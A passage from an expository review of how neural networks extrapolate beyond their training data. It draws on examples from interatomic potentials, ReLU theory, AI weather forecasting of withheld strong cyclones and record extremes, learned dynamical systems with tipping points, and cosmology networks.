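Most general-purpose potentials also lose accuracy under compression because near-equilibrium arrangements still dominate their training sets, according to *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (October 2026). The paper extends a standard benchmark to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, because potentials may rank differently there than at ordinary pressure.

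### Influences from outside the neighbourhood

More varied data can't help with an influence from beyond a local network's reach. The potential in *Evaluation of the MACE Force Field Architecture* (2023) has two layers that each extend 5 Å, so nothing more than 10 Å away can affect an atom's energy contribution. But electric forces have no such limit. In empty space, two particles that each carry the charge of one electron exert a force on each other of

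$$F = \frac{14.4}{r^2}\ \text{eV/Å}$$

with their distance $r$ in ångströms. At 20 Å, the force is 0.036 eV/Å. This is slightly less than MACE-MP-0's typical force error of about 0.045 eV/Å, the figure in *From GAP to ACE to MACE* (2024). In most materials, positive and negative charges also largely cancel at a distance. This helps to explain why the 2023 potential, despite its short reach, was up to ten times more accurate on large molecules than the best previous model without a distance limit.

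The cancellation can fail, for example near a charged surface, where many small forces add up in the same direction. If two atoms have identical surroundings out to 10 Å, but only one has such a surface 20 Å away, the network must predict the same energy contribution for both, whatever its training data. Checking whether the surroundings resemble the training data wouldn't reveal the error, because they may match it closely.

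## Values beyond the range of the training data

A simulator cannot rely on familiar parts when the parts themselves are new, as with the atoms at a crystal's surface or the three-quarters-full tank. If no change of variables brings such a case back into the training range, the network still produces a prediction, because its formula is defined for every input. That prediction depends on how the formula continues outside that range.

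### A straight line past the last point

Many networks are built on the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding several of these together gives a line with kinks in it. Suppose the true law is $y = x^2$ and the training examples are at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. This tiny network fits all three exactly:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The network's slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 3 above 1. At $x = 4$ it gives 10, but the true value is 16. At $x = 10$ it gives 28 instead of 100. If the true law were $y = 3x$, the network $3\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ would fit examples at the same three points, and its prediction of 12 at $x = 4$ would be correct.

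The examples alone don't guarantee that the line stays straight beyond them. Adding $5\,\text{ReLU}(x-3)$ to $f$ changes nothing at 0, 1 or 2, but raises the prediction at 4 to 15. Any ReLU network has a finite number of kinks, so it eventually becomes straight, but the last kink could be far beyond the training data. Predictions outside the training range therefore depend on which of these functions training selects.

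Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about this. Start at the origin and move outwards in any direction $v$. At a large distance $t$, a further step of length $h$ changes the output by a fixed amount per unit of distance:

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the network's actual slope approaches it at a rate of $1/t$. The theorem assumes a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions. But when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside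 the training range, with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

A second theorem gives a condition for getting a linear law right: the training data must cover every direction from the origin. If the data contain only positive $x$, the network $3\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ fits the law $y = 3x$ exactly, but at $x = -1$ it gives 0 instead of −3. In experiments with several inputs, the errors were much larger when one input had the same value in every example, as gravity does for pendulums on Earth.

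Most physical laws are nonlinear, so the practical remedy is to compute the nonlinear part separately and supply it as an input. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under each other's gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the networks did badly on masses and distances outside the training range. The researchers then added an input for each pair of bodies: the gravitational pull between them under Newton's law, up to a constant factor. The networks only had to add up these pulls, and their predictions outside the range improved considerably. The new inputs added no information, but choosing them required knowing the law of gravity.

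### Back towards the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, instead found that networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, for example when the researchers added noise to images. This constant was close to the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. With mean squared error, that answer is the average of the training outputs. For the three examples of $y = x^2$, it is $(0+1+4)/3$, or about 1.7, which is even further from 16 than the straight line's 10.

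Kang and colleagues saw this drift on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers. They propose that each layer's weights respond mainly to a few patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The layers also add constants that don't depend on the input, and these come to dominate the output. The researchers computed the output from the constants alone and found that it was close to the best single answer.

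In one of the exceptions, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages, further from the constant, as the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The two findings are compatible, as a network with two inputs shows:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2 + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

Suppose $x_2$ hardly varied in training, so the network has no weight on it. As $x_1$ grows, the output rises in a straight line without limit. If $x_1$ stays at zero and $x_2$ grows, the output stays at 2. Both results agree with the theorem, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

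Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that grow ever larger in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly studied new patterns of limited size, since even a very noisy picture has pixel values in the usual range. The output should therefore tend to follow a straight line as a familiar pattern is magnified, and tend to be constant for new patterns of ordinary size. This is an inference from the two set-ups, not a theorem, and it doesn't cover inputs that are both larger and differently shaped, such as an unusually violent storm.

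### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a real weather model on "gray swans", events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. To create such cases, they deleted strong storms from the training data.

The model was FourCastNet, a transformer that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, for the years 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. They prepared five training sets:

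- **Full** kept everything.
- **noTC** left out every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data.
- **Rand** was the control. It was the same size as noTC, but the researchers removed moments at random and kept all the strong cyclones.
- **noWP** left out strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only.
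- **noNA** left out strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, each from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. With 51 slightly different starting states per storm, the five networks for each training set produced 5,100 forecasts from each starting time.

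Hurricane Lee of 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Rand networks showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, with the pressure above 980 hPa throughout the five days. A forecaster relying on noTC would have expected a much milder storm and would have had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

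The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC networks had some skill for about a day. Then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the noTC networks predicted weakening. The Full and Rand networks also underestimated the storms somewhat, but predicted their development fairly well. Since Rand had no more data than noTC, the smaller training set can't explain the failure.

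The noTC forecasts therefore moved back towards pressures seen in training instead of continuing the trend from weaker storms in a straight line. This looks more like the drift that Kang and colleagues described, though the experiment didn't test whether the mechanism was the same.

The way the researchers removed the storms may have made the failure worse. Training used each state together with the next two, so they also had to remove the 12 hours before any strong storm. In the remaining data, a tropical cyclone at 990 hPa never fell below 988 hPa within 12 hours. This made storms near the cut-off look more likely to level off than they really are. A historical record that happens to contain no stronger storm doesn't have this bias. It is hard to know how much of the failure this bias explains.

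### Why the usual scores missed it

The noTC networks did about as well as the others on the standard measures of global accuracy. The core of a strong cyclone, if it is 600 km across, covers only about 0.06% of the Earth's surface, so even a very large error there hardly changes a global average. The noTC networks also did as well as the others on Category 1 and 2 storms, which were still in their training data.

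The cyclones' paths did not reveal the problem either. Sun and colleagues found similar track errors for the Full, Rand and noTC networks. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. A model can therefore predict where a storm will hit and still be badly wrong about its strength.

Checking the range of each variable would also have missed the problem. The noTC data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, but they came from storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues think these storms didn't help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds get much stronger as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and can have very low pressure with light winds. So a strong tropical cyclone was a new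 combination of pressure and wind for the network, even though its pressure was within the global range.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

The noWP and noNA networks did much better than the noTC ones on strong storms in the ocean basin whose strong storms had been removed from their training data. They predicted that every storm would strengthen, and for many they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the noWP networks were about as good as the Full ones. Sun and colleagues use the term "translocation" for predicting in one place a kind of event that the training data contained only elsewhere. They found it surprising because a network could have inferred the location from its inputs and learned separate rules for each ocean.

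Removing storms from one basin also removed fewer storms than were removed from noTC. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the moments deleted from noTC, and the North Atlantic for only 9%. The strong storms that remained had much the same relation between pressure and wind as the missing ones, while the storms at higher latitudes did not.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents *StormGen*, a generative rainfall model. Its developers excluded 96 records of the most extreme storms from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then had the model generate 32 versions of each from the initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms. Many of these versions fell in the excluded range. This need not contradict the noTC result, because the developers defined that range by combinations of duration and peak intensity, so a storm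 could be new without either value being new. They also tested only whether the model could produce such storms at all, which is easier than forecasting the right storm on the right day.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The same group studied a real, locally unprecedented storm. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). Averaged over a box 100 km wide, rainfall in ERA5 peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that box in the training data of the AI weather models GraphCast and FuXi was 33 mm.

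*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. The conventional model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the event fairly well.

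The wind and the humidity were each unusual for Dubai but not unprecedented. Together, though, they carried more moisture north than ever before there. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, concludes more generally that an event can break every record in one place and still be ordinary in a global training set.

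The case for translocation is weaker here than for the cyclones, because nobody retrained GraphCast without the similar storms. Sun and colleagues instead measured which parts of the world influenced the forecast for Dubai six hours later. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. They take this as support for translocation, but the support seems weak, because a network can use distant inputs without having learned anything from distant storms. Translocation also doesn't require distant inputs, since a purely local rule that applies everywhere carries over from one place to another, as with the row of black and white cells.

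FuXi's training data also included the similar storms, so having them there was not enough. Even GraphCast did poorly on five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type in 2020–2023, each with over 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to the general difficulty networks have in learning fine detail.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

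Case studies may be unrepresentative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses every case in 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places in the same weather event. The paper compares GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's conventional high-resolution forecast, HRES.

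The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. Its lead was greatest for short-range forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records. The further a heat record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing conventional models too quickly.

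Two replies in October 2026 argued that the comparison was unfair to the AI models. A network trained to minimise squared error should predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37, 39, 41 or 43 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 40 °C. On days that break the record, the average temperature is 42 °C, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. The underestimate grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is the best possible by squared error. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it is more like one draw from the four temperatures and isn't pulled towards their average.

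Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's conventional one for 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat were 21% and 24% better on a standard score. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the conventional ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles also did better when checked against 5,778 weather stations.

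A simple statistical correction reduced the conventional ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%. So it probably missed records mainly because its forecasts were biased or too close together, which has little to do with extrapolation. The AI ensembles still had better probability scores than the conventional ensemble after the correction.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles and found that they beat the conventional ensemble on heat and cold records at nearly every forecast length. The results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, the improvement for heat was 18–34% at the old record and 55–62% when the heat exceeded that record by at least two standard deviations of the yearly extremes.

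The larger figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from giving fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred in the data, and the conventional ensemble had predicted about eight times too many. On those 28 cases, one of the best AI ensembles had an error 18% larger than the conventional one.

The choice of reference data also matters greatly. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records over land and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but Wessel and colleagues found that only 317,000 were in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, the AI models predicted the size of temperature records better than HRES with ERA5 as the reference, but worse with ECMWF's analysis. For observed wind records, HRES was better with either reference.

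The evidence that AI forecasts have a general upper limit is therefore weak for temperature and somewhat stronger for wind. But none of these studies isolates extrapolation as the cyclone experiment did, because a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may have limits beyond their training distribution, and leave open whether the models can forecast unprecedented cyclones.

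### Forecasts of real cyclones

Meanwhile, AI models trained on the full record have become good at forecasting the paths of real cyclones.

They predict these paths better than HRES but have larger intensity errors than the operational physics-based forecasts, as Zhang and colleagues noted in a May 2026 presentation.

This success is consistent with the withheld-storm experiment. The experiment would lead us to expect good forecasts of a storm's path, since even the noTC networks predicted paths about as well as the others. The world has five to seven Category 5 cyclones in an average year, so decades of ordinary records contain many of them. An operational model trained on such records is like the Full networks, which predicted the development of strong storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Even if a hurricane is the strongest ever seen in the Atlantic, the model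 may have learned from similar storms in the Pacific.

A season's average score also depends mostly on storms of familiar strength. It tests extrapolation only if the season includes a cyclone stronger than any in the global training data, and one such storm would barely change the average. Sun and colleagues point out that climate change is making such cyclones more likely.

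## Regimes of behaviour absent from the data

Some systems switch to a different kind of behaviour under new conditions, as when a steady chemical reaction starts to oscillate or a steady flow becomes chaotic. This differs from a more extreme case of familiar behaviour, such as a cyclone stronger than any in the training data. The theory of dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule turns the present state into the next one, has terms for such changes and some exact results on when a network can predict them.

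### A ball in a double well

Picture a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. Friction slows the ball until it comes to rest at the bottom of one valley. If the ridge is at $x=0$ and the valley floors are at +1 and −1, a simple version of the rule is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = F(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}v, \qquad F(x) = x - x^3$$

where $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $F$ the force from the slope.

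The two valley floors are attractors, the states the system settles into. In other systems an attractor can be a repeating cycle or a chaotic motion. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. A starting point includes velocity as well as position, so the basins are not simply the left and right halves. A ball thrown hard enough from the right crosses the ridge and comes to rest on the left.

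Suppose that all the training data come from balls released at rest between 0 and 1.4. None of them crosses the ridge, so the data contain no negative positions. Each of these forces would continue the true one smoothly on the left:

- $x - x^3$, with a resting place at −1
- $x - 4x^3$, with a resting place at −0.5
- $x$, with no resting place at all, so that the ball rolls away for ever.

Releasing more balls on the right would not help to determine the force $F$ on the left. Assuming mirror symmetry (a case of equivariance) would, because $F(-x) = -F(x)$ gives the force on the left from the force on the right. Assuming that $F$ is a cubic polynomial would also work, since four exact measurements of the force determine the entire curve. But if the left valley has a different shape, both assumptions give a wrong answer, and the data from the right would not reveal the error.

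Tilting the landscape to the right adds a constant $h$ to the force. The tilt is a control parameter, a setting that stays fixed or changes slowly while the ball moves. As $h$ grows, the left-hand resting place and the top of the ridge move towards each other. At $h \approx 0.385$ they meet and vanish, and a ball resting at −0.58 rolls across to 1.15. This value of $h$ is a tipping point, meaning that a small further change in the control parameter leads to a different kind of long-run behaviour.

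### Why data from one basin are not enough

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved that the trouble with the second valley is general. Their theorem has three premises:

- The system has at least two attractors, and the training data come from only some of the basins. The data may be unlimited and free of noise.
- Motion in the unvisited basin does not eventually lead from every region of it to every other.
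- The candidate rules include every smooth rule, so the learner assumes nothing about the rule's form.

A problem is called strictly learnable if every candidate that is perfect in the basins visited during training is also perfect in the unvisited ones. Under these premises, the problem is not strictly learnable, because infinitely many candidates are perfect in the visited basins but wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere.

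The proof constructs them. Let $f$ be the true rule. Choose a patch of the unvisited basin away from its attractor, and a smooth function $\Lambda$ that is 1 in the middle of the patch and 0 outside it. Let $s$ be a rule with a false resting place in the middle of the patch. Then

$$g = f + \Lambda\,(s - f)$$

is identical to the true rule wherever there are data, but some balls that start in the patch never leave it. The false resting place can be at any of infinitely many points.

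The theorem does not rule out that a training method's inductive bias selects a candidate that is right everywhere.

Göring and colleagues also proved a positive result that drops the third premise. If the true rule is a weighted sum of functions from a given list, one trajectory from one basin is normally enough to determine the behaviour in every basin. The exception is a trajectory along which some weighted sum of the listed functions is always zero. For instance, $x^2+y^2-1$ is zero everywhere on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$, so adding any multiple of it to the rule leaves the fit unchanged.

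For the ball, a list that included the cubic term recovered both valleys from data on one. Without that term, the rule was correct only near the data, at best. *OrthoReg* (2026) considers a compromise for the same system, adding a neural network to a list that lacks the cubic term. The network can represent the missing term, but it has no data on that term in the unvisited valley, so the original problem returns for that part of the rule.

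A single run is a weak basis for modelling a system that settles down. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) cites a result that one trajectory can determine a system uniquely only if the system is chaotic. A ball that comes to rest, for example, traces one curve and never visits most of its possible states.

Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of network in the ordinary way, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one valley. All three failed on the other valley, although the same designs learned both when the data came from both. The researchers looked more closely at one kind, a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and found that more data from the first valley made no difference.

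They found two causes. The untrained networks had only one resting place when they started with the small random weights that make training practical, and training tended to erase any second one. When the researchers took 20 networks that already had both valleys right and trained them further on one valley, the error in the other rose about 20-fold, while the error in the valley they were trained on hardly changed.

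### Reservoir computers that found the second valley

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, had more success with reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed internal connections. Training adjusts only the output layer, by linear regression. To make a forecast, the user feeds in a short series of observations and then starts a rollout.

They used the same system as Göring and colleagues, a ball in a double well. Both groups used units that put the resting places at ±3.16, so the distances below are theirs divided by 3.16.

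A reservoir computer with 75 nodes was trained on ten trajectories of a ball that can come to rest on the left or the right. In all ten, the ball came to rest on the left. The network was then given the first ten observations of each of 36 new trajectories, which started in both basins (the regions of starting points that lead to each resting place). It predicted the wrong resting place in only one case. In a larger test with 22,500 starting points, the network received positions but no velocities, and its errors were concentrated near the boundary between the basins, where a tiny difference decides which way the ball rolls.

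Success depended on how widely the balls' starting positions and velocities varied in the training data. When these ranged up to about 2.2 or more, the reservoir trained on one basin did as well as one trained on both. With a range of only up to 1.3, its forecasts for the right-hand valley settled at a false resting point near 0.35 instead of the correct one at 1.

The shape of the basins may help explain this. Norton and colleagues drew starting points from both sides of the ridge and kept those that ended on the left. These included any balls that started on the right and crossed over, so the training data probably included many positions on the right. No ball in the data stayed there, so the basin was unvisited, but the force on that side was not entirely new.

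The harder test was a pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. The basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each magnet, are finely interwoven. A reservoir with 2,500 nodes trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet. Given 100 observations of each test trajectory, it predicted the right magnet in 67% of 90,000 cases from all three basins. Picking the magnet nearest the bob at the last observation was right 47% of the time. With only 25 observations, the reservoir's accuracy fell to 54%.

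All but nine of the 90,000 forecasts ended near a magnet. But in sample forecasts for one of the magnets not visited in the training data, the bob kept moving in a small loop instead of coming to rest. In many settings, a reservoir trained on all three basins captured them no better than one trained on fewer. Much of the remaining error therefore reflects the difficulty of the task.

Norton and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Many output layers can fit the training data, but the regression selects one with small weights, which may favour simple rules. This is compatible with the theorem because only the selected rule has to be right, not every rule that fits.

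A simple formula can still produce complex behaviour. The formula $x - x^3$, for example, produces two stable states. The recurrent networks of Göring and colleagues were instead biased towards simple behaviour, with one stable state. Göring and colleagues also tested a reservoir computer, which failed. They used fewer trajectories, a larger reservoir and a single observation to start each forecast, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

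### A smooth rule with an abrupt result

Predicting what lies beyond a tipping point can be easier than predicting an unvisited basin, because the long-run behaviour can change abruptly while the rule for a single step changes smoothly. A standard example is the logistic map:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t\,(1-x_t)$$

When the control parameter $r$ is between 2 and 3, $x$ settles at one value. As $r$ rises above 3, $x$ cycles between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. But the rule for one step is linear in $r$. From $x=0.5$, the next value is 0.5 at $r=2$, 0.75 at $r=3$ and 1 at $r=4$. A network that correctly extends this linear relationship to higher $r$ will also produce the chaos.

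*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes small transformers that received $r$ as an input and were trained only on values from 2 to 3. In rollouts at higher values, they reproduced the successive doublings of the cycle length, up to 128 steps. The training runs started at values of $x$ anywhere between 0 and 1, its full range, so the models had to extrapolate only in $r$. When the researchers shuffled the values of $r$ among the training runs, the doublings disappeared.

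A similar experiment trained a network on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, using only runs that came to rest. The network correctly predicted whether the system would come to rest for 593 of 625 combinations of two control parameters.

Single-step accuracy was again a poor guide to long-run accuracy. During one stretch of training on the logistic map, single-step error outside the training range fell by more than three quarters while error in long-run behaviour nearly tripled. The paper also cites another 2026 experiment in which transformers failed to predict an unseen collapse.

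### Splitting the features

These transformers received the control parameter as an input. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied models that have to infer it. Such a model trains on many versions of a system at once, and its weights for version $j$ are

$$\theta_j = \theta_c + l_j\,\theta_v$$

All versions share $\theta_c$ and $\theta_v$, but each has its own number $l_j$, called a feature. After training, the feature often tracks the real control parameter, so setting it to values beyond its training range should predict new behaviour. Earlier models of this kind mostly failed at tipping points, which Trede and colleagues attribute to three shortcomings.

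One problem is that a change in the feature shifts nearly all the weights, whereas a real control parameter usually affects only one or two terms of the equations. The extra effects can go unnoticed within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the parameter. To address this, the researchers restrict $\theta_v$ to a few independent patterns and add a penalty that pushes most of its entries towards zero.

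Another shortcoming is that a single feature ties the position of a resting place to the speed at which the system approaches it. Take the rule $dx/dt = -kx + h$, which has a resting place at $h/k$ and approaches it at rate $k$. If one feature controls both numbers, then

$$\frac{h}{k} = \frac{h_0 + h_1 l}{k_0 + k_1 l} \;\to\; \frac{h_1}{k_1} \quad \text{as } l \to \infty$$

The model's equilibrium stops moving as $l$ grows. If the real system's equilibrium keeps moving while the rate also increases, the model will eventually be wrong. Feature splitting avoids this by using two features. One controls only the weights that affect local rates of growth or decay, like $k$, and the other controls only the weights that shift the motion without changing those rates, like $h$.

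The remaining shortcoming affects models that jump from one time step to the next. Under the rule $dx/dt = px$, a step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies $x$ by

$$e^{p\Delta t} = 1 + p\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}(p\,\Delta t)^2 + \dots$$

A model that is linear in its feature can match the first two terms but not the third. Neither remedy above helps, but the size of the missing term gives a limit on extrapolation. If the user tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ per step, the limit is $|p\,\Delta t| \leq \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a time step of 0.01, $p$ can go up to 10. For several variables, Trede and colleagues give the condition

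$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat J_0 - I + l\,\hat J_1\big)^2 \right\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\hat J_0 + l\hat J_1$ is the matrix of the model's sensitivities, which describes how a small change in the present state alters the next one, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

They call the values of $l$ that satisfy this condition the reliable extrapolation range. Predictions outside this range are suspect, but predictions inside it can also be wrong, because the derivation covers only the error from the time step and assumes that the model has already learned the first-order part of the rule correctly. Models that learn the rate of change instead of the next state (neural ODEs) avoid the time-step error.

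### Tests across tipping points

Trede and colleagues tested feature splitting on the Selkov model, two equations for a chemical reaction in cells. They trained on 15 values of the inflow $b$ from 0.8 to 1.1, where the reaction always settles to a steady state, and tested on values from 0.3 to 0.8. According to the equations, the reaction oscillates when $b$ is between about 0.42 and 0.79 and is steady again below that. The models with split features predicted both transitions. Giving a standard model two features without splitting them did not have the same effect.

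For the Lorenz system, the training data covered 16 values of the control parameter $\rho$ from 5 to 22.5, and the tests went up to 35, past the onset of chaos at about 24 to 25. Without the penalty and the restriction on $\theta_v$, the models broke down at this transition. With them, the typical model followed the true behaviour well beyond it. Feature splitting alone was not enough, and combining all the remedies gave the lowest error. On the Selkov model, splitting accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the penalty did not consistently reduce the error further. Using both splitting and the penalty seems a sensible default, though the evidence is limited to two systems.

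Both training ranges ended close to the first transition, 0.01 away for the Selkov model. The return to a steady state at 0.42 is a harder test because its distance from the training range is greater than the range's width.

Trede and colleagues write that the method works without explicit knowledge of the control parameters, but this is true only of the training. To find the feature for a new case, they plotted the learned features against the known parameter values, fitted a curve and extended it. They also assume that the parameter enters the equations linearly, or in some other single form, and in only a few places. They acknowledge that these assumptions, which replace the theorem's premise that any smooth rule is possible, may not hold for every system.

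### Forecasting a real tipping point

These successes involved systems with only a few variables and known equations, which the researchers could simulate from many starting points and at many parameter values. An ecosystem or an ocean current usually provides only one record, most of it close to the present resting state. Norton and colleagues' reservoirs failed when trained on similar data.

When the equations are unknown, a small error in the assumed form can move the tipping point a long way. Suppose a feedback makes the real tilt of the ball's landscape $h + h^2$ instead of $h$. If the record covers only values of $h$ up to 0.05, the two differ by at most 0.0025, which measurement noise could easily hide. A model with a tilt of $h$ puts the tipping point at $h = 0.385$, but the ball tips at about $h = 0.30$.

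Noise in the system itself can also push the ball over the ridge early. With no tilt, the ball needs 0.25 units of energy to cross from the left-hand resting place. At a tilt of 0.3, it needs only 0.025, so a moderate disturbance could send it across well before the tipping point. Even a model with exactly the right force would need to include the size of such disturbances to forecast when the change will happen.

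A forecast of a real tipping point therefore depends on outside evidence that the assumed rule still holds beyond the recorded data. Göring and colleagues recommend guiding training with physical or biological knowledge and testing the model's new predictions by experiment. Such experiments are feasible for a chemical reaction, which a laboratory can repeat at other settings, but not for an ocean current that may tip only once.

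## Has the model learned the law or a set of cases?

In the double-well experiments, some networks were right about a valley for which they had no data on balls coming to rest. These networks may have learned the law of motion, while those that failed there may have only memorised examples. To test this, we need cases in which the law and the memorised examples lead to different predictions.

For example, a network might train on videos of balls rolling without friction at constant speeds between 2.5 and 4, and then have to continue a video of a ball with a speed of 1.5. A network that has learned the law of inertia would keep the ball at 1.5, while one that copies the most similar training example would speed it up to about 2.5. For a ball with a speed of 3, both would give about 3, so a test at speeds within the training range can't distinguish them.

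In the sense used here, a network has learned a law to the extent that one rule predicts its outputs in cases where copying similar training examples would give a different output. A network can meet this test for some kinds of case and fail it for others.

The test with the slow ball checks only the network's outputs, so passing it does not settle whether the network "understands" mechanics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, compares two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions. The other computes where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, then the direction from Earth to Mars. The account credits Kepler with a gain in understanding because he could derive the recorded positions from a compact model of the orbits. Understanding in this sense depends on what happens inside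 the predictor.

### Spheres and waves in a cosmology network

Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Simple lessons from complex learning*, tested a cosmology network on cases far simpler than its training data. Like the "fiducial" network described earlier, it trained on universes that all shared one set of parameters, and its output was a correction added to the Zel'dovich displacement. It trained on 180 simulations that began with random unevenness. The test cases were spheres and plane waves, for which physicists can calculate the answer from theory.

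The test used 24 spheres of uniform density, some denser than their surroundings and some emptier. The network agreed well with the exact solution for spheres that started moderately dense or empty, and deviated slightly for more extreme ones. Much of this deviation came from the edge of the sphere, which the network blurred.

In the single plane waves, particles shift back and forth along the direction of the wave, as air does in a sound wave. The network predicted the final strength of the longest waves to within 1%, and of somewhat shorter ones to within 3%. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the Zel'dovich approximation is already exact for a single wave of this kind, so the network had to add almost nothing to its input.

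The test with two waves is stronger. When the waves run in different directions, they interact and create new waves that are absent from the input. In second-order theory, the strength of the new waves is proportional to $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, so the effect is zero for parallel waves and largest for perpendicular ones. The network reproduced this strength over a wide range of wavelengths. Its predictions were too weak when the second wave was longer than the region it can process at once. For short waves, its predictions were stronger than the reference simulation's but closer to the theory, because the simulation's limited number of particles weakens short waves.

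The last test used transverse waves, in which particles move sideways, like points on a shaken rope. Sideways motion doesn't compress matter, so gravity has nothing to amplify and the displacement levels off. The network made these waves grow exactly as fast as compressing waves. It also added compressions that should not have been there.

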